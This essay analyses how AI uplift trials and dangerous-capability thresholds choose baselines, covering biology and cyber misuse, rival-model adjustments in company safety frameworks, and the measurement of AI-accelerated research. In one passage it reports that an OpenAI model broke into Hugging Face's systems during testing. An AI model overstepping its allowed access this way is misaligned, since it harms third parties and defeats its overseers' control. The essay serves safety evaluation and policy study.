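Another six biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better. The trial therefore offers three baselines for that group: biologists with only the internet, biologists with the previous model, and the AI working alone. Plans made with Mythos Preview had about 2.3 fewer critical failures each than plans made with the previous model. The biologists added no measurable benefit over the AI working alone, and their plans had slightly more failures.

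The smaller differences could be due to chance or to how Anthropic ran each trial. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, though it is hard to see why the newer model would have hurt them. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The difference between the biologists and the AI alone is even smaller, at 0.3 points, and the AI's score comes from just five plans.

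Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, "when AI models were much less capable." A group with only the internet in 2026 only approximates this fixed baseline, because the web has gained three years of published research since 2023. The approximation will get worse each year, and if the newer material is useful, it will tend to make uplift look smaller.

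Anthropic did not run this virology trial when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 or Mythos 5.1 in September. The June tests had an internet-only control group in chemistry, but it contained three people, compared with seven who had the model. For biology, Anthropic instead used exercises in which every team had AI.

### If the control group had AI

If Active Site had let its control group use chatbots already available to the public, the trial would have measured the effect of safety filters, because the AI group used the same companies' models with the filters switched off. If the control group had instead used a chatbot from 2023, it would probably have done a little better than with the internet alone, which would have reduced an effect that the trial was already too small to detect.

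The novices in the Scale AI study also used publicly available models. If the control group had used the same models, the two groups would have been identical and the expected uplift would have been zero. With an older model, the uplift would have been between zero and the measured value. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, people scored 10% without AI and 41% with it. If an older chatbot had raised the control group's score to 30%, the uplift from the newer models would have been 11 points instead of 31.

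In Anthropic's virology trial, the people with Opus 4.6 served as the second control group. Their results show that Mythos Preview improved on what Anthropic's customers could already use, but not whether it improved on the best model from any company, which is what an attacker would compare it with.

Giving the control group AI changes the uplift but not how well people with the new model perform. In the Scale AI example, they score 41% regardless of the control group. If researchers publish that score and every control group's score, readers can calculate the uplift over whichever baseline they need.

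### When everyone has the same model

An uplift trial compares similar people using different tools. Anthropic's newer exercises instead give every team the same model and vary the teams' expertise, which is a better way to find out whether AI can replace scarce experts.

Suppose that generalists score 30 on a task without AI and specialists score 50. With AI, the generalists score 60. An ordinary trial would report an uplift of 30 points and note that the generalists now beat unaided specialists. But the specialists can use AI too:

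| Specialists' score with AI | Specialists' lead without AI | Specialists' lead with AI | Does AI replace their expertise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 20 | 2 | Almost entirely |
| 85 | 20 | 25 | No, their lead has grown |

The ordinary trial never tests specialists with AI, so it can't show whether AI replaces expertise or helps specialists even more than it helps others. The difference matters for security. If AI replaces expertise, a group that wants to cause harm no longer has to recruit one of the few people who have it. If AI helps specialists more, recruiting one is still an advantage, and governments can still learn something by watching who tries to.

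In the June 2026 exercise, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts in the relevant field, and the other three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic concluded that access to the model appeared to have cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

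With only six teams, this result is suggestive at best. If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five. The exercise also had no teams without AI, so it did not measure how large the specialists' lead would have been without it. If neither group could have produced a good plan in 16 hours unaided, the time limit might have hidden the specialists' advantage. Each generalist also had a partner who was an expert in using AI, which a lone attacker might not have.

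Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher because they noticed technical problems the model had missed, such as two parts of a plan that might interfere with each other. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans were the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Both exercises were small, but together they are better evidence than either alone, and both suggest a small gap between specialists and generalists who have the same AI.

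The November exercise was less favorable to generalists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that a team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report on one biology task. No report on that task had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This may mean that expertise still matters more when the work is harder, although one winning team is weak evidence.

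Anthropic also asked graders how long the work would have taken without AI. They estimated an average of 72.5 working days for the June plans and 15 for the November reports, even though the November model was more capable. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show progress between models. On the November task, the estimate rose from 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5 to 15 for those written with the November model. All of these estimates are guesses, because no control group did the work without AI. Graders may find it hard to imagine working without AI, especially if they now use it every day.

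Anthropic relies heavily on these small exercises. It judged that the September model could not stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists, which is one of its capability thresholds. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, finds that this judgment depends mostly on weaknesses that people found when they worked with the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the same decision about the November model but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

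### Shifting baselines

The people who run uplift trials know about many of these problems. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 about 16 studies, six of which concerned biology. The median study had 110 participants. The interviewers grouped the difficulties under nine headings, from choosing what to measure to interpreting the results. They considered only one difficulty specific to language models, which is that the AI can change during a study.

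According to the METR post, four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Participants in the AI group got GPT-5 in August, with about two weeks left, and another new model a few days before the end. Their results are an average over several models, and they did most of the work before the newest ones arrived. Paskov and colleagues suggest that researchers use fixed versions of a model. That makes the result easier to interpret, but the model may be out of date by the time anyone reads about it.

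The control group's tools change too, as companies build AI into search engines and office software. Active Site enforced its ban on AI well. Only four people in its control group admitted to using AI for the study, all of them occasionally, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. But Active Site controlled the computers, the network and the room, which few studies can do. It also forbade participants to study at home, but had to rely on their word that they didn't.

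The same model could give more uplift in a later trial, because a person who had never used a chatbot in 2025 may be good at it by 2027. Active Site's training session reduced the differences between participants, but four hours is little compared with the practice people now get at work or school. Participants also know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot. Those without AI may try less hard if they think they have the worse tools, which would make the uplift look larger than it is.

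Paskov and colleagues propose shared conventions for baselines and control groups, along with standard sets of tasks. If every trial included the same internet-only group, for example, researchers could compare models from different years. Secrecy makes this difficult, since the interviewees did not expect three of the 16 studies ever to become public, for security or commercial reasons. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the researchers' account may miss problems that are common inside the companies.

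Uplift trials can also be too slow to finish before a model's release. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The METR author proposes running large trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using benchmarks in between. If a trial found a problem after release, the company could then tighten the model's safeguards. This would not work for open-weight models, which developers cannot take back.

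### Should uplift be the main measure of safety?

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that AI companies should make uplift a core measure of safety. Most current tests examine what a model writes. Red-teaming, where testers try to get harmful answers out of a model, often ends once they succeed, without anyone checking whether a person could use the answer or could have found the same information with a search engine. A model might produce alarming text that helps no one, or give harmless-looking advice that helps an attacker a great deal.

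They recommend at least three groups for each study: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If the scores are H, A and T, then

uplift ratio = T / H

synergy ratio = T / max(H, A)

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10% alone and 41% with AI, and the average model alone also scored 41%. AI raised the novices' score about fourfold (an uplift ratio of about 4), but novices with AI did about as well as the average model alone (a synergy ratio of about 1). Without the AI-alone group, a reader might have credited the result to good teamwork. This matters to a company choosing safeguards because a test of the model alone would have predicted the score of novices with AI almost exactly.

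A ratio is easy to compare across studies, but like any relative measure, it doesn't show how often the control group succeeded. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it could easily happen by chance. If unaided novices succeed 6.6% of the time, as in Active Site's trial, a control group of six has about a two-in-three chance of containing no successes.

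Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want larger trials. Most behavioral research takes the most care to avoid claiming an effect that isn't there, but with dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect is worse. They propose that a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. Before calling a model safe, a company should also have to show that any uplift is below a limit it set in advance, rather than just that it found no significant difference.

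By that standard, Active Site's result is more informative than its lack of a significant difference suggests. The margin of error for the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the control group's success rate, which rules out a fivefold increase for similar novices using mid-2025 models. But a 2.62-fold increase would mean that about 17% of novices succeed. Whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold a company or regulator sets.

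Uplift trials measure how the average participant performs, but a serious attacker may be more patient, better at using AI, or part of a team. This is the strongest reason to doubt that uplift should come first. Vaccaro and colleagues recognize this problem and would vary participants' training and tools to find the conditions under which a model helps most. For ethical reasons, researchers can also test only harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and they would first have to show that success on a stand-in predicts success on similar tasks.

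To save time, Vaccaro and colleagues also propose using benchmark scores to predict the uplift from a new model, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift is high. This would require fitting a formula to the results of many earlier trials, and there are still very few. Active Site's experience is another reason for caution, since the models it used did very well on biology benchmarks.

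Their proposal defines "human alone" as people without AI who have the other resources "typically available to them", so that the comparison is realistic. When few people used chatbots, a control group without AI could easily be realistic. In 2026 a realistic group would often use AI, and a group without it would represent only how people worked in the past. Adding a fourth group with the best AI already available to the public would allow comparisons with people both with and without existing AI. Anthropic's virology trial came close to this design with 33 plans in all, and the METR author notes that adding another model to a trial is straightforward once the participants are in place.

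## Which baseline should thresholds for dangerous capabilities use?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. All three define thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. Most of these thresholds compare people who have the model with people at an earlier date or without AI. Elsewhere in the frameworks, the companies allow themselves to consider what rivals' models can already do.

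### The wording of the thresholds

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures uplift against a baseline "without generative AI". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known weapons, with no stated baseline, and another for novel ones.

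| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | What the model must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known threats | Anyone with a basic technical background | Tools of 2021 | Meaningful help in creating the threat |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | People with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Significant help in getting and using a weapon |
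| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist |

A baseline of 2021 tools is almost the same as one without generative AI, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The best models of 2023 include GPT-4, so people in Anthropic's baseline already have some help from AI. Anthropic gives 2023 only as an example, in a footnote, so it could choose another year.

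For cyberattacks, Google again compares with a world without generative AI, but OpenAI specifies no baseline year. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Read literally, this baseline moves, because once one model has removed a bottleneck, later models can't remove it again. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the thresholds moderately worrying, especially the one for cyberattacks.

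OpenAI's higher cyber threshold, "Critical", doesn't require a comparison with humans. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". Testers can check this by running the AI alone, so the result doesn't depend on what tools people had in 2021 or have now.

A framework that uses a fixed baseline can also contain a moving one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, sorts biological and chemical risks into tiers. A model belongs in Tier 1 if it offers only a minimal advantage over public information or search engines, and in Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. Because search engines now include AI summaries, a model could add little to those of 2026 but a great deal to those of 2021, and so fit both tiers. Specifying a year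 in the Tier 1 definition would remove the overlap.

These baselines may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised to "evolve" the company's Preparedness Framework. During testing, one of OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical cyber threshold. Axios described the change as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

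The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published as of early December. OpenAI applied its thresholds when it released Astra in September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Its description of the planned changes covers monitoring, alignment and security during training, but doesn't mention the 2021 baseline.

### The ratchet

Suppose that 2% of novices succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and that each new release raises the success rate by three percentage points. Suppose also that a company has to strengthen its safeguards when a model adds at least 10 points.

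| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over no AI | Gain over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 2 | 8% | 6 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 11% | 9 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 14% | 12 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 32% | 30 points | 3 points |

The gain over no AI is 3*n* points after *n* releases, so it passes 10 at the fourth release. The gain over the previous model is always 3 points, so it never triggers the safeguards, as in the earlier example of a regulator's alarm. By the tenth release, 32 of every 100 novices who try would succeed, compared with two at the start.

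A later fixed baseline only delays the safeguards. If the first release was the best model of 2023, people in a 2023 baseline use it and succeed 5% of the time. The success rate is nine points above that with the fourth release and 12 points above it with the fifth, so the company acts at the fifth release, one later than with the 2021 baseline.

Updating the baseline every few releases is a compromise that can fail completely. If the company updates it after every third release, the measured gain climbs to nine points and then resets to zero, so it never reaches the 10 points that trigger safeguards. Updating after every fourth release would trigger them on time. Which intervals are safe depends on how fast the models improve, which the company can't know when it writes the rule.

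A company could also stay below the threshold by releasing models more often. A single model that raised success from 2% to 14% would trigger safeguards under either baseline. If the company spread the same improvement over four releases, it would trigger safeguards only under the fixed baseline.

Competition can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose two companies take turns releasing the models in the table, and each compares its new model with the other's latest. Both can truthfully report that each release added only three points, while the success rate rises from 2% to 14%.

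Small gains are also much harder to measure. By a standard formula, a trial needs roughly 76 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 14%, but about 1,900 in each to detect a rise from 11% to 14%. The larger trial would cost about $47 million at the same cost per participant as Active Site's laboratory trial. A company that compares a new model with its previous one in an affordable trial will therefore usually find no significant difference, even when the new model helps more.

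With a fixed baseline, a company can also prepare before it reaches the threshold. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. In the example, an alert at seven points would go off at the third release, one release before the threshold. If models began to gain six points per release, the first would reach six points without an alert and the second would reach 12, so the alert would have to be set at four points instead. Google says it may move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

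### Where rivals come in

Once a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to decide which safeguards are enough. At this stage all three companies may take rivals into account:

| Company | What it may consider | What it may change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model with weaker safeguards | How strong its own safeguards must be | No meaningful increase in overall risk, a public statement, and stronger protection than the rival's |
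| Google | The abilities and safeguards of other public models | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and how well to protect the model from theft | Internal approval |
| Anthropic | Risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose | Whether to go ahead | A published comparison with competitors, and approval by two oversight bodies if the argument plays a major role |

Google gives the reasoning most directly, writing that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept less security for a model that is no better than a less protected one elsewhere, because a thief would gain little by stealing Google's.

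OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a model. Its three conditions then make the exception harder to abuse, but they don't remove the ratchet. The condition of "no meaningful increase" in risk needs a baseline, and if OpenAI judges each adjustment separately, several small increases could add up to a large one. The promise to remain more protective than the rival also requires little if that rival is careless. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and the rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could fall to 51% and still keep that promise, although it would probably break the condition on overall risk.

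Another part of OpenAI's framework has no such conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI could therefore give some weight to rivals' models without announcing an adjustment.

Anthropic has to be more open about the total risk. It promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. A decision that relies heavily on marginal risk also needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These requirements don't prevent the company from going ahead, but readers can see how much risk it has accepted because others were taking it too.

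### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to use regardless of what its rivals do from the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic writes that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

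In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) adds three practical difficulties. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The American political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

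The last point is the strongest, because promising safeguards that nobody can deliver protects no one. But it applies only to the highest levels of safeguard. Anthropic also reports that its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, introduced in May 2025, proved feasible at a reasonable cost without help from other companies, and it plans to maintain or improve them. The collective action argument therefore doesn't justify dropping safeguards that a single company can afford.

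Anthropic still makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads in developing a model that could automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. If every company made only the second promise, they could all end up with strong safeguards. But the promise would never take effect if they all began with weak ones. One company would then have to strengthen its safeguards first, or a government would have to make them all do so together.

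### The case for a moving baseline

Safeguards on one model may achieve little if an equally good one is available for free. Suppose a company is about to release the fourth model in the example, with which 14% of novices would succeed, and anyone can already download a rival's model with which 11% would. If perfect safeguards drive every attacker to the rival's model, the success rate falls only from 14% to 11%. The moving baseline gives this three-point difference, while the fixed baseline gives 12 points, which overstates what the safeguards would achieve.

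The safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 to secure its systems. It also estimated that monitoring its models for unauthorized actions took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Filters against misuse also sometimes block honest users' legitimate research. A company that would gain three points of protection from these safeguards might do more good by spending the money on vaccines or better DNA screening.

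How much the safeguards achieve depends on how many attackers actually switch. Some won't know about the rival's model, or won't be able to run it. If a share *s* of them switch and the rest return to working without AI, the benefit in points is

14 − [11*s* + 2(1 − *s*)] = 12 − 9*s*

The benefit of a company's safeguards is three points if everyone switches and 7.5 points if only half do. A company that assumes everyone will switch is therefore assuming the lowest possible benefit from them.

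It also matters whether the rival can still add safeguards. Suppose that both models are available only through their developers' own services:

| Who adds perfect safeguards | Best option left for attackers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The 14% model | 14% |
| Only the company with the weaker model | The 14% model | 14% |
| Only the company with the stronger model | The 11% model | 11% |
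| Both | No AI | 2% |

Acting alone, one company achieves nothing and the other achieves three points, but together they achieve 12. If each company considers only its own marginal effect, both may reject safeguards that would be well worthwhile if both adopted them. An agreement or a law could prevent this, and the fixed baseline shows the potential gain. If the weaker model is open-weight, though, three points may be all the other company can achieve.

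A fixed baseline doesn't require a new control group for every test. This weakens a separate argument for moving the baseline, which is that a control group today, like Anthropic's internet-only group, can only approximate one from 2021. Once researchers have a baseline figure of 2%, "10 points above the baseline" means a success rate of 12%. They can then test each new model with a group that uses it and compare the result with 12%. The task and the kind of participant must stay the same, so standard tasks would make such a threshold practical.

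If nobody measured the success rate in 2021, researchers have to estimate it, but an imperfect estimate may not matter much. Suppose the true rate was 2%, but researchers estimate 5% because they test an internet-only group today and the web has improved. That error would delay the safeguards by one release, just as the 2023 baseline did. Using the previous model as the baseline to avoid this error would prevent the safeguards from ever triggering.

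A fixed threshold becomes less informative after models cross it, because crossing it then shows only that a new model is above a level earlier models had already passed. Companies can address this by adding higher thresholds, as OpenAI has done with "Critical", or by publishing the success rate itself.

### When defenders have AI too

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers. Suppose a company suffers 10 serious break-ins a year when neither side has AI, 40 when only the attackers have it, and 15 when both do. AI then adds 30 break-ins a year if only the attackers have it, but five if both sides do. Only the first increase would cross a threshold of 10 additional break-ins a year.

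Google's baseline "without generative AI" describes the world before the model but doesn't specify what tools defenders have afterward. Google does consider defenders in its security recommendations. It argues that a cyber-capable model doesn't need very high security against theft because of automated cyberdefense and social adaptation, whereas defenses against some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats are difficult to build. For example, vaccinating a country's population takes much longer than the few days in which a software company can release a fix.

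Defenders benefit from finding a flaw only after they have fixed it. Consider a simple model in which attackers obtain an AI that immediately reveals *n* flaws in a program, and defenders fix *r* of them per day. The number of open flaws falls steadily to zero over *n*/*r* days. Adding up how many are open on each day gives a total exposure of about

*n*² / (2*r*)

With 200 flaws and five fixes a day, the exposure is 4,000 flaw-days. If defenders get the AI 30 days before attackers do, they can fix 150 flaws in that time. That leaves 50 flaws and cuts the exposure to 250 flaw-days, a reduction of about 94%. A short period of early access can therefore provide much of the protection that people expect from permanent restrictions.

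If a better model finds 400 flaws instead of 200, defenders have to fix them four times as fast to keep the exposure the same. Better tools for finding flaws won't help defenders much unless they also write, test and install fixes faster. Real attackers won't find every flaw on the first day, but they may need only one, and many organizations install updates late.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides some evidence about the flaws such models can find. It reports that OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also discovered two previously unreported flaws and used them in a working attack. OpenAI was still disclosing these two flaws to V8's maintainers when it published the results on September 1.

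In other tests, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected browser, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. Attacks like these depend on a chain of flaws, so defenders may be able to stop an attack by fixing just one. *Path to Astra* gives no figures for how many flaws defenders had found and fixed with OpenAI's models, so the tests show that attackers could gain a great deal but not whether defenders would keep up.

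The baseline should include AI-equipped defenders only if defenders actually have access to the AI. In a cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues that advanced cyber capabilities spread quickly and that trusted defenders need broad access to them. But when it launched Astra, it planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and to defenders more widely later. It also warned that safety checks could slow or stop legitimate defensive work. A hospital that couldn't use Astra, or had nobody to install the fixes, would have been in the same position as a defender without AI.

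The restrictions also hold back attackers. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the filters let trusted defenders through but stop most attackers, defenders gain the head start that is so important in the calculation above. Reports on such programs should therefore include how many defenders have access and how quickly they fix what they find.

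OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold already depends partly on defenders, because it applies to attacks on "hardened" systems. If defenders use AI to strengthen their software, the standard for "hardened" will rise, and a model that would have met the threshold in 2026 might not meet it in 2028. That is sensible if the threshold is meant to measure danger to real systems. Researchers who also want to track AI's ability over time would have to keep copies of the 2026 software and test new models on them.

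OpenAI was able to act on this threshold quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations of Astra "over the past few days" and concludes that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused the internal work that didn't yet meet its new security controls, without needing a control group or waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Companies can't test biological misuse this way if the question is whether a person could follow the model's advice in a laboratory.

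### Timing, cost and gaming

The choice of baseline affects when safeguards begin, what they cost, and how a company could avoid them. The timing below comes from the ratchet example, except in the last row:

| Baseline | When safeguards begin | Main cost | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI, or the tools of 2021 | Fourth release | Safeguards on every later model that is as capable | Choose an unusually skilled control group |
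| The best AI of 2023 | Fifth release | Keeping old models available for tests | Choose a strong old model and train people to use it well |
| The company's previous model | Never | Very large trials, and harm from the missing safeguards | Release improvements in smaller steps |
| Rivals' public models | Only with a lead of 10 points or more | Harm that builds up while companies match one another | Test just after a rival's release |
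| Defenders with AI (cyberattacks) | When attackers gain more than defenders can offset | Tests of both sides, and early access for defenders | Count defenders who lack access, or flaws found but not fixed |

A fixed baseline burdens honest companies more, but it leaves dishonest ones fewer ways around it. If a company has to publish its control group's result and keep using it, it can choose the group badly only once. A moving baseline gives it a new opportunity at every release. It is better to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, then consider rivals' models when choosing safeguards, and explain the decision publicly each time. The three companies' frameworks already come close to this for weapons, but their clauses on rivals are weaker because only OpenAI and Anthropic attach special conditions to them.

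### The rules in Europe and California

Developers now have legal reasons to write such frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for a similar framework for systemic risks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both, and announced it in May as an application of relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The 2021 baseline comes from that earlier framework, so OpenAI evidently thinks a fixed baseline is compatible with both sets of rules.

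The Californian law comes closest to choosing a baseline itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as signed in September 2025, excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model. A developer can point to a textbook or a website, but not to a rival's chatbot, to show that its model's answer adds nothing. For information, this baseline is close to Google's baseline without generative AI. The exclusion doesn't cover other kinds of help, such as working out why an experiment failed.

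OpenAI's legal framework also covers much smaller harms than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. The legal framework defines systemic risk to include a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet the threshold for biological help to novices is worded the same in both. "Meaningful" help ought to mean a smaller gain when the harm is 50 deaths, because less capable attackers could cause it. OpenAI doesn't say in either document how large a gain counts as meaningful.

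In its framework for the European code, OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This would be a useful check on arguments about rivals. If OpenAI accepted a risk because a competitor offered an equally dangerous model without safeguards, it would have to reconsider once the competitor added them, though that might never happen if the competitor's model were open-weight.

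## How is AI's contribution to AI research judged when researchers already use AI?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also set thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. Anthropic sets a separate threshold for this partly because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers in its policy, including weapons. Researchers who test whether AI helps people with weapons can still recruit novices and keep them from using chatbots. An AI company can't easily do that with its own researchers, who use AI all day, so it has to estimate how fast its research would go without AI.

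### The baseline in each threshold

| Threshold | What the AI must do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | The pace of 2024 (second test only) |
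| Google, acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster | "Historical rates" |
| Google, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google's researchers |
| Anthropic, replacement | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost | Anthropic's researchers |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of progress | The fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, and the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect |

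OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of a fifth of the usual time. Its researchers already had chatbots in 2024, so the baseline already reflects some help from AI. OpenAI requires stronger security for a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

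Google doesn't say which years count as historical. If Google kept moving those years forward, a steady acceleration might never look substantial, just as a series of small gains can fail to reach a misuse threshold. Anthropic avoids this by using a baseline from before AI contributed significantly, and by requiring the earlier pace to have lasted at least three generations of models.

The replacement thresholds differ in cost and scope. An AI that costs four times as much as the people it replaces could meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. "Any team" could mean every team or just one, and a single team with routine work would be much easier to automate. Neither company states whether the AI has to match what its researchers could do unaided or what they now do with AI, and the removal test shows that these differ.

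Google allows itself to use its own research progress as evidence of whether its models speed up AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research than it does, so if its models aren't speeding up its own work, they probably aren't speeding up anyone else's. Weapons are different because an attacker may try harder than Google's testers to get help from a model.

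### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, the computing power used for training triples each year and better algorithms make each unit of computing three times as useful, for a 9-fold yearly gain in "effective" computing. A company that doubles this rate achieves an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an 18-fold gain.

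Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Cotra works out how large the difference might be, and Anthropic's numbers help illustrate her reasoning. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined improvement to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that means three years' algorithmic progress in one.

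Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling that pace takes nine times as much labor. More generally, if overall progress is to be *a* times as fast, algorithmic progress has to be 2*a* − 1 times as fast, because computing provides half of the normal progress and doesn't speed up. The required increase in labor is then

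L = (2*a* − 1)²

| Pace of overall progress | Gain in effective computing per year | Labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 1 |
| 1.2 times | 14-fold | 2 |
| 1.5 times | 27-fold | 4 |
| 1.7 times | 42-fold | 6 |
| 2 times | 81-fold | 9 |

Doubling researchers' productivity therefore speeds up progress by only about a fifth. The table also shows how far apart the companies' thresholds are. If a research engineer's help is worth as much as a second researcher's, OpenAI's High threshold is in the 1.2 row. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is in the last row, and OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, is well beyond it.

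Cotra's own estimate for doubling progress is slightly higher, at perhaps ten times the labor, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, she says, since a large team gets less done per person. The estimate is very uncertain, and it would be lower if researchers could make do with fewer experiments.

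### METR's trials with developers

The most direct way to measure what AI adds is to have the same people do some of their work with it and some without it. METR did this between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one.

In METR's study, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Fortune reported that the result surprised both the developers and METR's researchers. The AI tools in the study are now outdated, and the developers already knew their code very well, but the result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

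METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
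| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

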